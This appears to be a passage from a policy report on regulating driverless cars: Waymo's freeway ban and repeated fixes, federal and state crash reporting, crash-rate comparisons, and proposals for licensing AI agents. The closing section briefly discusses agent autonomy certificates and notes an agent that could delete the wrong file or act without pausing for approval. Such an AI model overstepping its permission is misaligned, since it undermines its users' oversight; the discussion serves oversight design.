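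A better test would use many different closures. Engineers could set them up on a track with missing cones, contradictory signs, lanes that close partway along, and police cars blocking the road. The DMV or an outside expert could choose some of the layouts without telling Waymo in advance, making it harder for the company to fix only the cases it already knew about. The November order would allow such a test. To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain, and this time the DMV decides whether the evidence is good enough. Potter reports that the DMV has set no timetable.

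### A repair that has to balance two hazards

Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. Drivers must stop for a bus while its red lights flash, and some Waymo cars stopped but set off again too early. The company described an update to correct this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had failed. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

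Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these episodes suggest, and two repeated faults don't show that the company is careless. But they do show that a company can find a plausible cause, install a correction across its fleet within weeks, and still have the same kind of incident afterwards. One reason is that these repairs often reduce one danger at the risk of increasing another. In May the freeway software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards and too little to staying out of the construction zone. If Waymo now overcorrects, a car might brake hard in fast traffic because of a few stray cones. Tests of a repair therefore need to cover the opposite mistake as well as the original one.

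Limiting where the cars drive is a much more dependable remedy in the short run, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot drive into a freeway work zone, even if its software is bad at recognizing cones. Waymo had already used this remedy for flooded roads that spring, tightening the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent repair. NHTSA recorded that all the affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April.

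The DMV's restriction was in this sense a better tool than the suspension it used on Cruise, because it removed the known danger before anyone was hurt and let the company stay in business. But it has not yet led to a fix. Cruise had one ready within about a month, for a fault in one unusual sequence of events, whereas Waymo's changes in April, June and November all failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes. Given that record, the DMV would have good reason to demand stronger proof than for a first fault, and to let Waymo back in steps, perhaps starting with a few freeways at hours when no roadworks are scheduled.

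## Did safety lessons travel between states and companies?

When California barred Waymo from its freeways, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states. Lessons spread easily within a company but less easily to a rival company or an official in another state. Economists have long doubted that people learn as much from state experiments as Justice Brandeis hoped.

### Why a state might wait for its neighbour

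A state that allows a risky trial may face crashes, use up officials' time and anger voters. If the trial leads to a good rule, other states can copy it without running a trial themselves. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) showed how this free-riding discourages politicians who want to stay in office from trying new policies.

Suppose two identical states are each considering a trial that costs $30 million and has a 50 percent chance of producing a rule worth $100 million to any state that adopts it. A state acting alone should run the trial, because its expected gain is $50 million minus the $30 million cost, or $20 million. But if its neighbour is running a trial, the state does better by waiting. It can expect $50 million without running its own, whereas a second trial would raise the chance of at least one success to 75 percent, for an expected gain of $75 million minus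 $30 million, or $45 million.

| | Second state runs a trial | Second state waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First state runs a trial** | $45 million each | First gains $20 million, second gains $50 million |
| **First state waits** | First gains $50 million, second gains $20 million | Nothing |

Together, the two states would gain $90 million from two trials and $70 million from one. But each would rather wait while the other runs a trial, and if both wait, they gain nothing.

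*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) gives the general conditions under which a state runs its own trial or waits for a neighbour's. Let p be the chance of success, k the cost of a trial, and 1 the value of a successful policy. A lone state runs the trial if p > k. If an identical neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The second state therefore waits if k > p(1 − p). For example, if p is 0.5 and k is 0.3, a lone state would run the trial, but a second state would wait because p(1 − p) is only 0.25.

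They also ask which policies states will try. States have different needs, so a copied rule may fit badly. If adapting the neighbour's rule costs $20 million, waiting is worth only $40 million, the same as running a second trial. If adapting costs more, the second state runs its own trial. The first state can therefore discourage free-riding by choosing a policy that its neighbour would find hard to copy. "So I choose a policy that fits me perfectly," Callander told Stanford GSB (2015), his business school. Callander and Harstad find that fairly similar states may choose a hard-to-copy policy even if it suits them less well too. The states would do better overall if each chose a policy closer to what the other could use, but neither has a reason to.

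A central government can change these incentives if states expect it to impose one state's policy on all of them later. States then compete to have their policy chosen, which can encourage them to run trials and pick policies that others could accept. But some states end up with a rule that suits them badly.

In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, Strumpf (2002) is more hopeful about leaving policy to the states. When there are several policies to try, a state learns more from testing a new one than from repeating its neighbour's trial, so free-riding can lead to a useful variety of experiments.

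The theory doesn't fit the decision to allow driverless cars very well, because companies pay for the cars and engineers. A state that goes first may also win jobs, which is why Arizona's governor was keen to have Uber. There is also no sign that Arizona wrote its rules to be hard to copy.

Free-riding better explains why states collect so little data. A state has to pay to collect and check reports, while every other state can read whatever it publishes. Requiring reports may also drive some business away. In 2024 Buckley and colleagues interviewed five companies for the District of Columbia's transport department and reported that light reporting requirements, combined with strong consumer demand, make a place much more attractive to the companies.

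### The federal crash reports

The most important shared record comes from a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies (now 106) to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the current version, which NHTSA issued in April 2025 and put into effect that June.

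For a vehicle with automated driving, the company has five days after learning of a crash to report it if:

- someone died or went to hospital
- an airbag deployed
- the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user
- a vehicle had to be towed.

The company reports less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month, but only if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something rather than being hit.

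The 2025 version requires less reporting than the previous one. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline for reporting a death or a hospital-treated injury, added the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes. It estimates that the paperwork will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

Giving companies five days instead of one could make the first report more accurate, because engineers have time to study the data. Cruise's report on the day after its San Francisco crash left out the dragging, so quick reports aren't always useful. But if every car in a fleet has the same fault, NHTSA may now hear about it four days later while the other cars keep driving.

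NHTSA sees the complete reports. Other regulators, rival companies and the public get a version that the agency publishes monthly, which leaves out personal details and anything companies claim is confidential business information. According to Buckley and colleagues, the 2023 version of the order let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and parts of the written account. NHTSA says it has kept the same approach.

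Officials in other states would especially need those details. If a car crashes in Phoenix, an official in Austin will want to know whether Austin's cars run the same software. NHTSA says federal law prevents it from giving confidential information to state governments. The transport departments of Texas and Virginia were among those that raised concerns about the confidentiality or accuracy of the published data when NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026.

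The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. NHTSA declined to add mileage because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, and can ask a company for its mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for NHTSA, but other readers can't calculate a crash rate from the reports. Buckley and colleagues count nearly 2,000 reported crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2025, most of them reported by Waymo. A company that does most of the driving would probably report the most crashes, however safe its cars were.

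NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may have reported the same crash with different details. The 2025 amendment changed the data fields, so the older reports are in a separate archive.

This order does not require companies to report near misses. NHTSA rejected requests to include them because of the extra work for companies. Waymo would not have had to report its two dozen closed-lane incidents of 2026 under the order, because by its account there were no collisions. Yet those incidents revealed a dangerous fault before anyone was hurt, which is when a warning is most useful to other states.

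### What the states record

State reports could fill these gaps, but each state asks for something different.

| Authority | What companies report | Mileage | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV, after deployment | Crashes and immobilizations | Yes | The DMV, which has published crash reports company by company |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Trips, waiting times, passengers, wheelchair access and unplanned stops, every quarter | Yes, during passenger service | The commission and the public, in anonymized form |
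| Arizona | Crashes and other notable events, by informal request | No | State officials, with part of the log online |
| Pennsylvania, during testing | Road types and encounters with hazards such as work zones, twice a year | Yes | The state, and on request the municipalities where testing takes place |

Arizona should be one of the best places to learn from because it has had a public driverless taxi service since 2020, but it has no reporting law. According to Buckley and colleagues, officials ask companies about crashes covered by the federal order and anything else likely to worry the public. They then judge from the description whether the automated car was at fault, and check their log against the federal data every month. They have no mileage figures and have not asked what time of day the incidents happened. If a fleet doubled its driving and had 50 percent more crashes, Arizona's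 log would show the increase but not that crashes per mile had fallen by a quarter.

California's Public Utilities Commission collects much more. In November 2024 it began requiring companies with more than 300 passenger trips a quarter to report every time a car stopped when it should have been moving. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department had to count such stops itself. The commission seems to have learned from the city's complaints. Other states and companies can read the results, but by the time of the District's study, only Waymo and Cruise had filed reports under the commission's deployment programme, and Cruise's reports ended in 2024.

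Pennsylvania requires companies testing there to report how often their cars encounter active work zones, school zones, emergency vehicles, tunnels and snow. A similar count would help the California DMV judge Waymo's closed-lane incidents, because two dozen failures would be alarming in a thousand encounters with closures and much less so in a hundred thousand. Miles driven are a poor substitute, since a car can travel a long way without passing a work zone.

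State officials told Buckley and colleagues that they struggled to extract useful information from the data they demanded. Common measures would help, and NHTSA has started planning some. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned federal rule on assessing how well automated vehicles perform. NHTSA would first seek comments on how to do this, and expects eventually to choose repeatable tests of driving skills and metrics for tracking safety. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road. Until such rules exist, a state can't easily check whether a company that did well in another state would also do well under the first state's measures.

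### Investigations and recalls

A federal investigation can lead to repairs on every car a company runs, even when the crash reports come from one state. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped traffic, and hit objects partly blocking the lane. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one crash caused a minor injury.

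Avride said its incidents had become less frequent per mile driven. But in August it recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes, merge or veer without leaving enough room. It planned to update all of them by the end of the month, less than four months after the investigation began.

In this case, a pattern of mostly minor crashes led to a correction before anyone was seriously hurt. Texas would have struggled to use its own law, which sets a high bar for intervening on safety grounds, so it benefited from a federal agency that could act on weaker evidence.

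Avride learned the most, because it had the sensor data and the code. NHTSA could demand whatever it needed for the investigation. Rival companies and other states could read a description of the dangerous behaviour, which might prompt a rival to test its own cars for it. But a rival's engineers couldn't tell from a description of a car cutting in too closely whether the cause was a bad prediction, a blocked sensor or an aggressive setting. They would have to check their own system for a similar weakness and then work out their own repair.

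Sometimes NHTSA addresses the whole industry instead. In July 2026 the head of the agency told self-driving companies that they must quickly deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The warning reached companies that had not yet had such an incident, but it came almost three years after San Francisco's fire department made public its 55 reports of the same problem.

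### What companies keep to themselves

Companies have a real argument for confidentiality. Finding a rare fault can take millions of miles of driving and a great deal of money, and a company that had to publish everything it learned would be paying for its rivals' research. It would then have less reason to look for faults, which is the same free-rider problem that exists between states.

This argument is much stronger for keeping secret how a company fixed a failure than for keeping secret what went wrong. Cruise could have told every other company, without handing over any code, that its car lost track of a person after a collision. The other companies could then have recreated the same situation on a test track. They all benefit from preventing another such crash, since the public may blame driverless cars in general.

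All five companies that spoke to Buckley and colleagues said they complied with the federal order and state rules, but none would commit to disclosing more. Buckley and colleagues also concluded that no company had been "entirely transparent" about the errors behind publicly reported dangerous or disruptive driving. The sample is small and the interviews took place in 2024, but these are the companies that would have to share the safety lessons.

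Companies can also limit what local officials see. Pennsylvania gives municipalities a company's notice of testing on request, but the company may first black out whatever it considers confidential or a trade secret. A city might therefore know that tests are coming but learn little about the cars.

A state can get around NHTSA's confidentiality limits by asking companies directly for their crash reports. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the final text of its 2026 rules, requires applicants to supply copies of the crash reports they sent to NHTSA in the previous year. The DMV should therefore be able to see details that NHTSA cannot pass on. Other states could require the same with little extra work for companies, which have already written the reports.

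### Lessons built into the rules

California's truck rules go further by counting test miles driven in other states. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reported that the December 2025 draft allowed up to 400,000 of the 500,000 test miles in each phase to come from outside the state. The final text kept those figures, so a company can drive up to 800,000 of the required million miles elsewhere. If it later wants to change where or how its trucks operate, up to 200,000 of the 250,000 new test miles can come from other states.

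The out-of-state miles count only if the company gives California the reports it would have filed for testing in California. These include each truck's mileage and hard braking, copies of its federal crash reports, and every failure that stopped the system from driving reliably, with the causes. The roads and conditions must also be the same as, or comparable to, those planned for California.

A company testing trucks in Texas now has a reason to record failures that Texas doesn't ask about, because reporting them to California lets it avoid repeating most of its work there. California in turn gets evidence from roads it doesn't control. It had a practical reason to accept testing from other states, since companies had gained their experience elsewhere while its ban lasted. But Texas does not automatically receive the reports, even though the failures happened on its roads.

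Taxi companies get no such credit and must drive all their required test miles under California permits. This is partly reasonable because one freeway resembles another more than central San Francisco resembles suburban Phoenix. Even without counting out-of-state miles, California could ask taxi companies to report failures in other states, since a fault in recognizing cones matters in San Francisco as well as Phoenix.

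According to Buckley and colleagues, Pennsylvania may suspend a company's testing if one of its vehicles is in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. The state may also do so if the company's vehicles share driving software with any other automated vehicle involved in such a crash. The company must disclose these crashes, and the state may suspend its testing for failing to do so. Pennsylvania therefore would not have to wait for a fault to hurt someone on its own roads. The rule would be less useful for a failure like Waymo's, in which nobody was injured.

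### Which lessons changed anything?

Two states can have similar rules without one having learned from the other. Callander and Harstad cite earlier work by Volden, Ting and Carpenter showing how hard it is to tell whether a policy has spread or states have reached the same answer separately. States also copy each other for reasons other than safety. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, note that legislators often point to neighbouring states when promoting a policy, often because they fear losing people or businesses.

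The best-documented lessons each stayed within a single company. Cruise, Waymo and Avride each changed their whole fleet after incidents in one or two states. They could do this because the cars in a fleet share software, and recalls put the changes on the public record.

There is much less evidence that companies learned from their rivals. Buckley and colleagues found some movement towards common training for emergency crews and more standardized procedures for handling the cars, which would help a firefighter who meets several companies' vehicles in one night. It is harder to find a company that publicly changed its driving software because of another company's recall. Engineers may well read rivals' recall notices and quietly correct their own software, but outsiders cannot tell.

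California's truck credit is the clearest case among the states of a rule that relies on experience elsewhere. Earl Adams, a former federal trucking official, told FreightWaves that California seemed to be adjusting its rules as other states and the federal government worked out theirs. He also said he had sent federal staff to observe California's public sessions in 2023. He did not name a specific safety lesson that California had taken from another state. Adams now works for PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks and wants access to California.

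Legal language has spread more visibly than safety lessons from operating driverless cars. Buckley and colleagues describe the 2019 model state law and SAE International's levels as particularly influential on state laws. A state can adopt this shared language without learning anything more about how often driverless cars fail.

Buckley and colleagues report that states take part in discussions to share good practice and align their rules. The District of Columbia paid for a detailed study of what other places had done, a sensible step before allowing driverless taxis. Virginia had no formal rules when the researchers conducted their interviews in 2024. It hoped to align its future rules with those of neighbours such as the District, but the District was still studying other places' rules.

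## Are driverless cars safer, and do permits deserve the credit?

On city streets, Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. Outsiders can't tell whether this is true of any other company's cars, because the others do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. It is much harder to show that permits made Waymo's cars safe.

### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

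By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
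|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The percentage reduction was largest for single-vehicle injury crashes (2 against an expected 72) and for those between vehicles at junctions (15 against 404). It was smallest for rear-end collisions (88 against 169).

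To calculate crash rates for human drivers, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for each county, keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because that gives a fair comparison with a single company's fleet. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles.

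The researchers also raise the injury crash rate for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, while driverless-car companies must report theirs. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

Both adjustments favour Waymo. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The choice of streets matters more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix, and the city accounts for over half of the crashes expected of human drivers. Leaving out San Francisco lowers the reduction from 82 to 73 percent.

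Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The most recent paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Anyone can also download the list of crashes Waymo counted and match it to the federal reports.

### Two other ways of counting

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of the remaining 736 to the police.

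Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The mileage figures still came from Waymo, because nobody else has them.

Teoh and colleagues' benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, far below the 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. They used data from the whole urban area, did not weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. By their figures, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in San Francisco was only 35 percent lower than human drivers', though its rate of injury crashes was 76 percent lower.

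A harsh test combines the least favourable number from each source. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67, which includes trivial injuries, is still 47 percent below the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues give for humans. Waymo's cars are therefore safer, but how much safer is quite uncertain.

Insurance claims also suggest that driverless cars are safer. In two studies, the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers from the same postal districts. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the larger study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Claims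 depend on who is liable, so they partly show who was responsible for a crash, which crash counts do not.

### What the data can say about deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of driverless Waymo travel, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance in the same places. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

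At the same human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show a lower rate with the usual statistical confidence. Six is probably too high an estimate, because nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and fewer people die on slow roads.

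Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion. It does not publish deaths separately but groups them with serious injuries, and that category contains only about three crashes. The true number could be slightly higher, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations only covered crashes that humans had, so they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

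### Tesla, Cruise and the missing miles

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the other companies' crash rates can't be known without their mileage.

The most important gap is in the data on Tesla, because it now has the largest registered fleet in Texas. To compare Tesla with Waymo, researchers would need its driverless miles in each city, counted separately from the miles of its Bay Area cars, which have human drivers, and of any cars with a safety monitor. They would also need to know how much remote staff helped the driverless cars.

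Tesla's cars already drive enough miles for a useful comparison, with 558,000 in their best week up to mid-October. Over ten weeks at that pace on Austin's streets, average human drivers would have about 18 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and cars as safe as Waymo's would have about 3. Tesla could settle the main question with a few months of properly separated data.

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police. Cruise said it had driven more than five million miles by October 2023. If nearly all of those miles were driverless, Cruise had roughly 8 such crashes per million miles, about five times Waymo's rate in San Francisco. Cruise drove mostly on slow, crowded city streets, which could explain part of the difference. But an earlier comparison within San Francisco, described in Brookings' *The evolving safety and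 policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024), also found that Cruise crashed considerably more often than Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates because mileage data is lacking. In rear-end collisions, human drivers hit the car in front about as often as they were hit from behind, while driverless cars hit the car in front only about an eighth as often as they were hit. Waymo dominates this sample too, and the estimate becomes very imprecise without its crashes. The method also shows only what types of crash a company's cars have, not how often they crash.

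Jang's work also shows a weakness in the federal reports, which include crash accounts written by the companies themselves. Jang used a language model to identify from these accounts which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7 of them. The companies' wording seems to have influenced the model's answers. Anyone who relies on the written accounts should check them against the other data.

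### Objections to the comparison

Critics say the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that unimpaired drivers cover perhaps 200 million miles per death, according to Brookings. The figure for all drivers is about 74 million. If sober, attentive drivers also had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo would have 64 percent fewer than they do, compared with 82 percent fewer than the average.

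Waymo replies that no reliable benchmark of this kind exists, because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. The average is also the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary traffic with driverless taxis. But a taxi passenger usually chooses between Waymo and a professional driver. Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* cites an early San Francisco study that found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for Uber. The true gap is probably larger, because Waymo had to report every minor scrape and Uber's drivers did not.

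Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people aboard means fewer who can be hurt, however the car drives. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Jang found that 28 percent of serious driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers, and that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of this gap. Waymo's best answer is its airbag figures, since airbags open whether or not the car is carrying a passenger. The rate of crashes in which an airbag opened was also 82 percent lower.

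Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark accounts for this fairly well on city streets by using human crashes from the same areas. It provides no evidence about snow or freeways, and it excludes near misses, such as a car entering a closed lane. The totals also combine many software versions, so they cannot show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before it.

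### The same cars under four sets of rules

If strict permits made the cars safer, one might expect Waymo to have a better safety record in California than elsewhere. Waymo publishes its figures by city, which allows a rough comparison.

| City | State rules | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | California: staged permits | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
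| Los Angeles | California: staged permits | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Phoenix | Arizona: self-certification | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| Austin | Texas: brief authorization, enforced since May 2026 | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | Georgia: registration and insurance | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |

Waymo's injury rate is higher in California, at about 0.76 per million miles for the two areas together, than in Arizona or Texas, but this does not mean that permits cause crashes. California has both the largest and the smallest reductions in the table under the same rules, so differences between cities, such as the roads, the traffic and the quality of the human benchmark, matter a great deal.

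Comparing states would miss the effect of permits even if their roads were identical. Smith and Wansley point out that every car in a company's fleet has, in a sense, the same driver. If California's DMV had pushed Waymo into fixing a fault, Georgia would have benefited without issuing any permits, and the table would show no difference between the two states.

Comparing two companies under the same rules is a better test. Waymo and Cruise went through the same California permit process, but Cruise apparently had a much worse crash rate. The permits therefore did not guarantee a particular level of safety.

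The permits also produced little of the evidence on deployed cars. Smith, who advises the state of California, and Wansley note that companies gave the DMV their mileage and uncensored crash accounts during testing, so it had a rough idea of their crash rates. Under the rules in force before April 2026, the DMV did not require either from companies with a deployment permit. Most of what the public knows about Waymo's safety comes from NHTSA's reporting order and from mileage that Waymo chose to disclose.

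### Caution, liability and reputation

Waymo had reasons to be careful apart from permits. It tests each new version of its software against its own criteria before release. In 2017 Teoh and Kidd found that cars from its predecessor, Google's self-driving project, crashed at a rate 64 percent below that of human drivers. California did not yet have permits for driverless operation, although it already regulated testing and Google's cars had safety drivers.

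Liability pushes in the same direction. A taxi company that owns the cars and supplies the driving system is an obvious target for a lawsuit after a crash, and Waymo's parent, Alphabet, is rich enough to pay. Reputation may matter even more. Teoh and colleagues remark that for both Uber and Cruise, one notorious crash was enough to damage public confidence and shut down the company's programme.

But Uber and Cruise faced the same threats and were not careful enough. Lawsuits and bad publicity also come after someone has been hurt, and a manager under pressure to catch up with a rival may decide to take the risk. These threats probably work best on a company that has plenty of money and expects to be in business for a long time, which describes Waymo better than it described the other two.

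Smith argues that a company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy for the safety of its cars, because regulators can't observe long-term performance in advance. On that view, a permit is useful partly because the company has to answer questions, and the regulator can see whether the answers are honest. California learned about Cruise's honesty this way, which mileage totals would not have shown.

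The strongest argument for permits is that they took a company with a poor record off the road and later kept Waymo off freeways when it repeatedly failed there. There is much less reason to credit them with Waymo's low crash rate on city streets. California's process may have improved Waymo's habits, but nobody can observe how the company would have behaved without it.

### The cost of waiting for a safer driver

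Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* that if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, every month a regulator holds them back causes avoidable harm. They note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills that would have set national rules for driverless cars. They write of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom earlier deployment might have saved, although they do not blame all the deaths on the delay or estimate how many it caused.

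Suppose California had made Waymo wait six more months in San Francisco, and the company had lost half the 13.5 million driverless miles it covered there in 2024. Waymo's benchmark implies that its cars avoid 6.04 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, so the delay would have caused about 41 more injury crashes, including two or three with a serious injury or death. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply that the cars avoid 0.96 per million miles, so the delay would have caused six or seven more.

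This estimate assumes that:

- each lost Waymo mile would have replaced a mile of human driving, and not a bus ride or a walk
- the cars would have been just as safe six months earlier
- Waymo would have lost miles at the 2024 pace, although a new service starts more slowly
- the regulator would have learned nothing during the six months that made the cars safer.

Delays lead to more preventable crashes as fleets grow. In an update on its first 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over four million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, parking the whole fleet for six months would have led to about 23 more such crashes.

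The number of deaths is still small because the fleet is small. It drives four million miles a week, or 208 million a year, while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At the national average of 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have fewer than three fatal crashes in 208 million miles. To prevent a large share of the 278,000 deaths, companies would have needed a much larger fleet years before they had a car that worked without a driver.

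Arizona's experience suggests that permits were not the main obstacle. The state welcomed the industry from 2015 and imposed few requirements, yet Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and took four years to reach 20.9 million a year there. Its mileage grew faster in San Francisco under much stricter rules, from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, most likely because the technology was more mature by then. A national law might have attracted more investment, but it could not have produced a finished system in 2018.

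Supporters of faster approval also cite a RAND study. According to Waymo's summary, the researchers found through modelling that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, says in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

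Both arguments are sound once a regulator knows that a car is safer than a human driver. California's Public Utilities Commission did not know this about either Waymo or Cruise when it approved them on the same day in August 2023. A faster process would have sped up both approvals. If regulators had comparable crash rates for every company, they could approve good systems sooner with less risk of approving bad ones. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles kept separate. Companies already track their mileage, so the rule would cost them little.

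## Which staged licences have been proposed for AI agents?

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California must give an outside authority evidence at each stage, and the authority can withdraw its permission. Most proposals for licensing AI agents leave out at least one of these requirements. Some only register agents, and others grade their autonomy without requiring a company to progress through the levels in order. The proposal closest to California's permits is a scheme for robots.

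### Certificates that cap autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" based on their five levels, which describe the role left to the user. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its AI model, its tools and the environment it works in. The developer would submit the agent to a third party, which could be a government body, a non-profit or a company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, arguing that the agent will behave at the chosen level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

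A developer that gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment would have to renew the certificate, though minor changes could get a faster review. This is stricter than California's rules for driverless cars, which allow new software without a new application.

But the certificate would not show that an agent is safe. An agent certified at the middle level must consult its user but can still delete the wrong file afterwards. A developer could also apply for the top level with no record at the lower ones.

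The proposed test has a weakness too, because it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much help it will wait for. The tester first runs the agent with no help, and if it completes enough of the tasks, it counts as fully autonomous. If it fails, the tester offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. A careless agent that fails alone would therefore get a low autonomy grade even if nothing in its design makes it stop and ask.

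Feng and colleagues also worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who approve whatever the agent suggests. They conclude that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval. The operator of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona had far more control than a single click provides, but was apparently watching television.

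### What an agent can do and what it may do

Two papers from 2026 separate what a machine can do from what its operator permits. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Reviewers grade an agent's capability from C1 to C5, and the grade sets the highest permission the agent can receive, from A1 to A5. If they then judge the risk unacceptable, they consider a lower permission. An agent that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

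| Level | User's role in Feng and colleagues | What that user can do | Human's role in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help | Calls the agent for single tasks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares the work, takes over at any time | Takes the agent's advice and does the acting |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, asks for changes | Supervises an agent that acts |
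| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and approves consequential actions | Sets goals and limits in advance |
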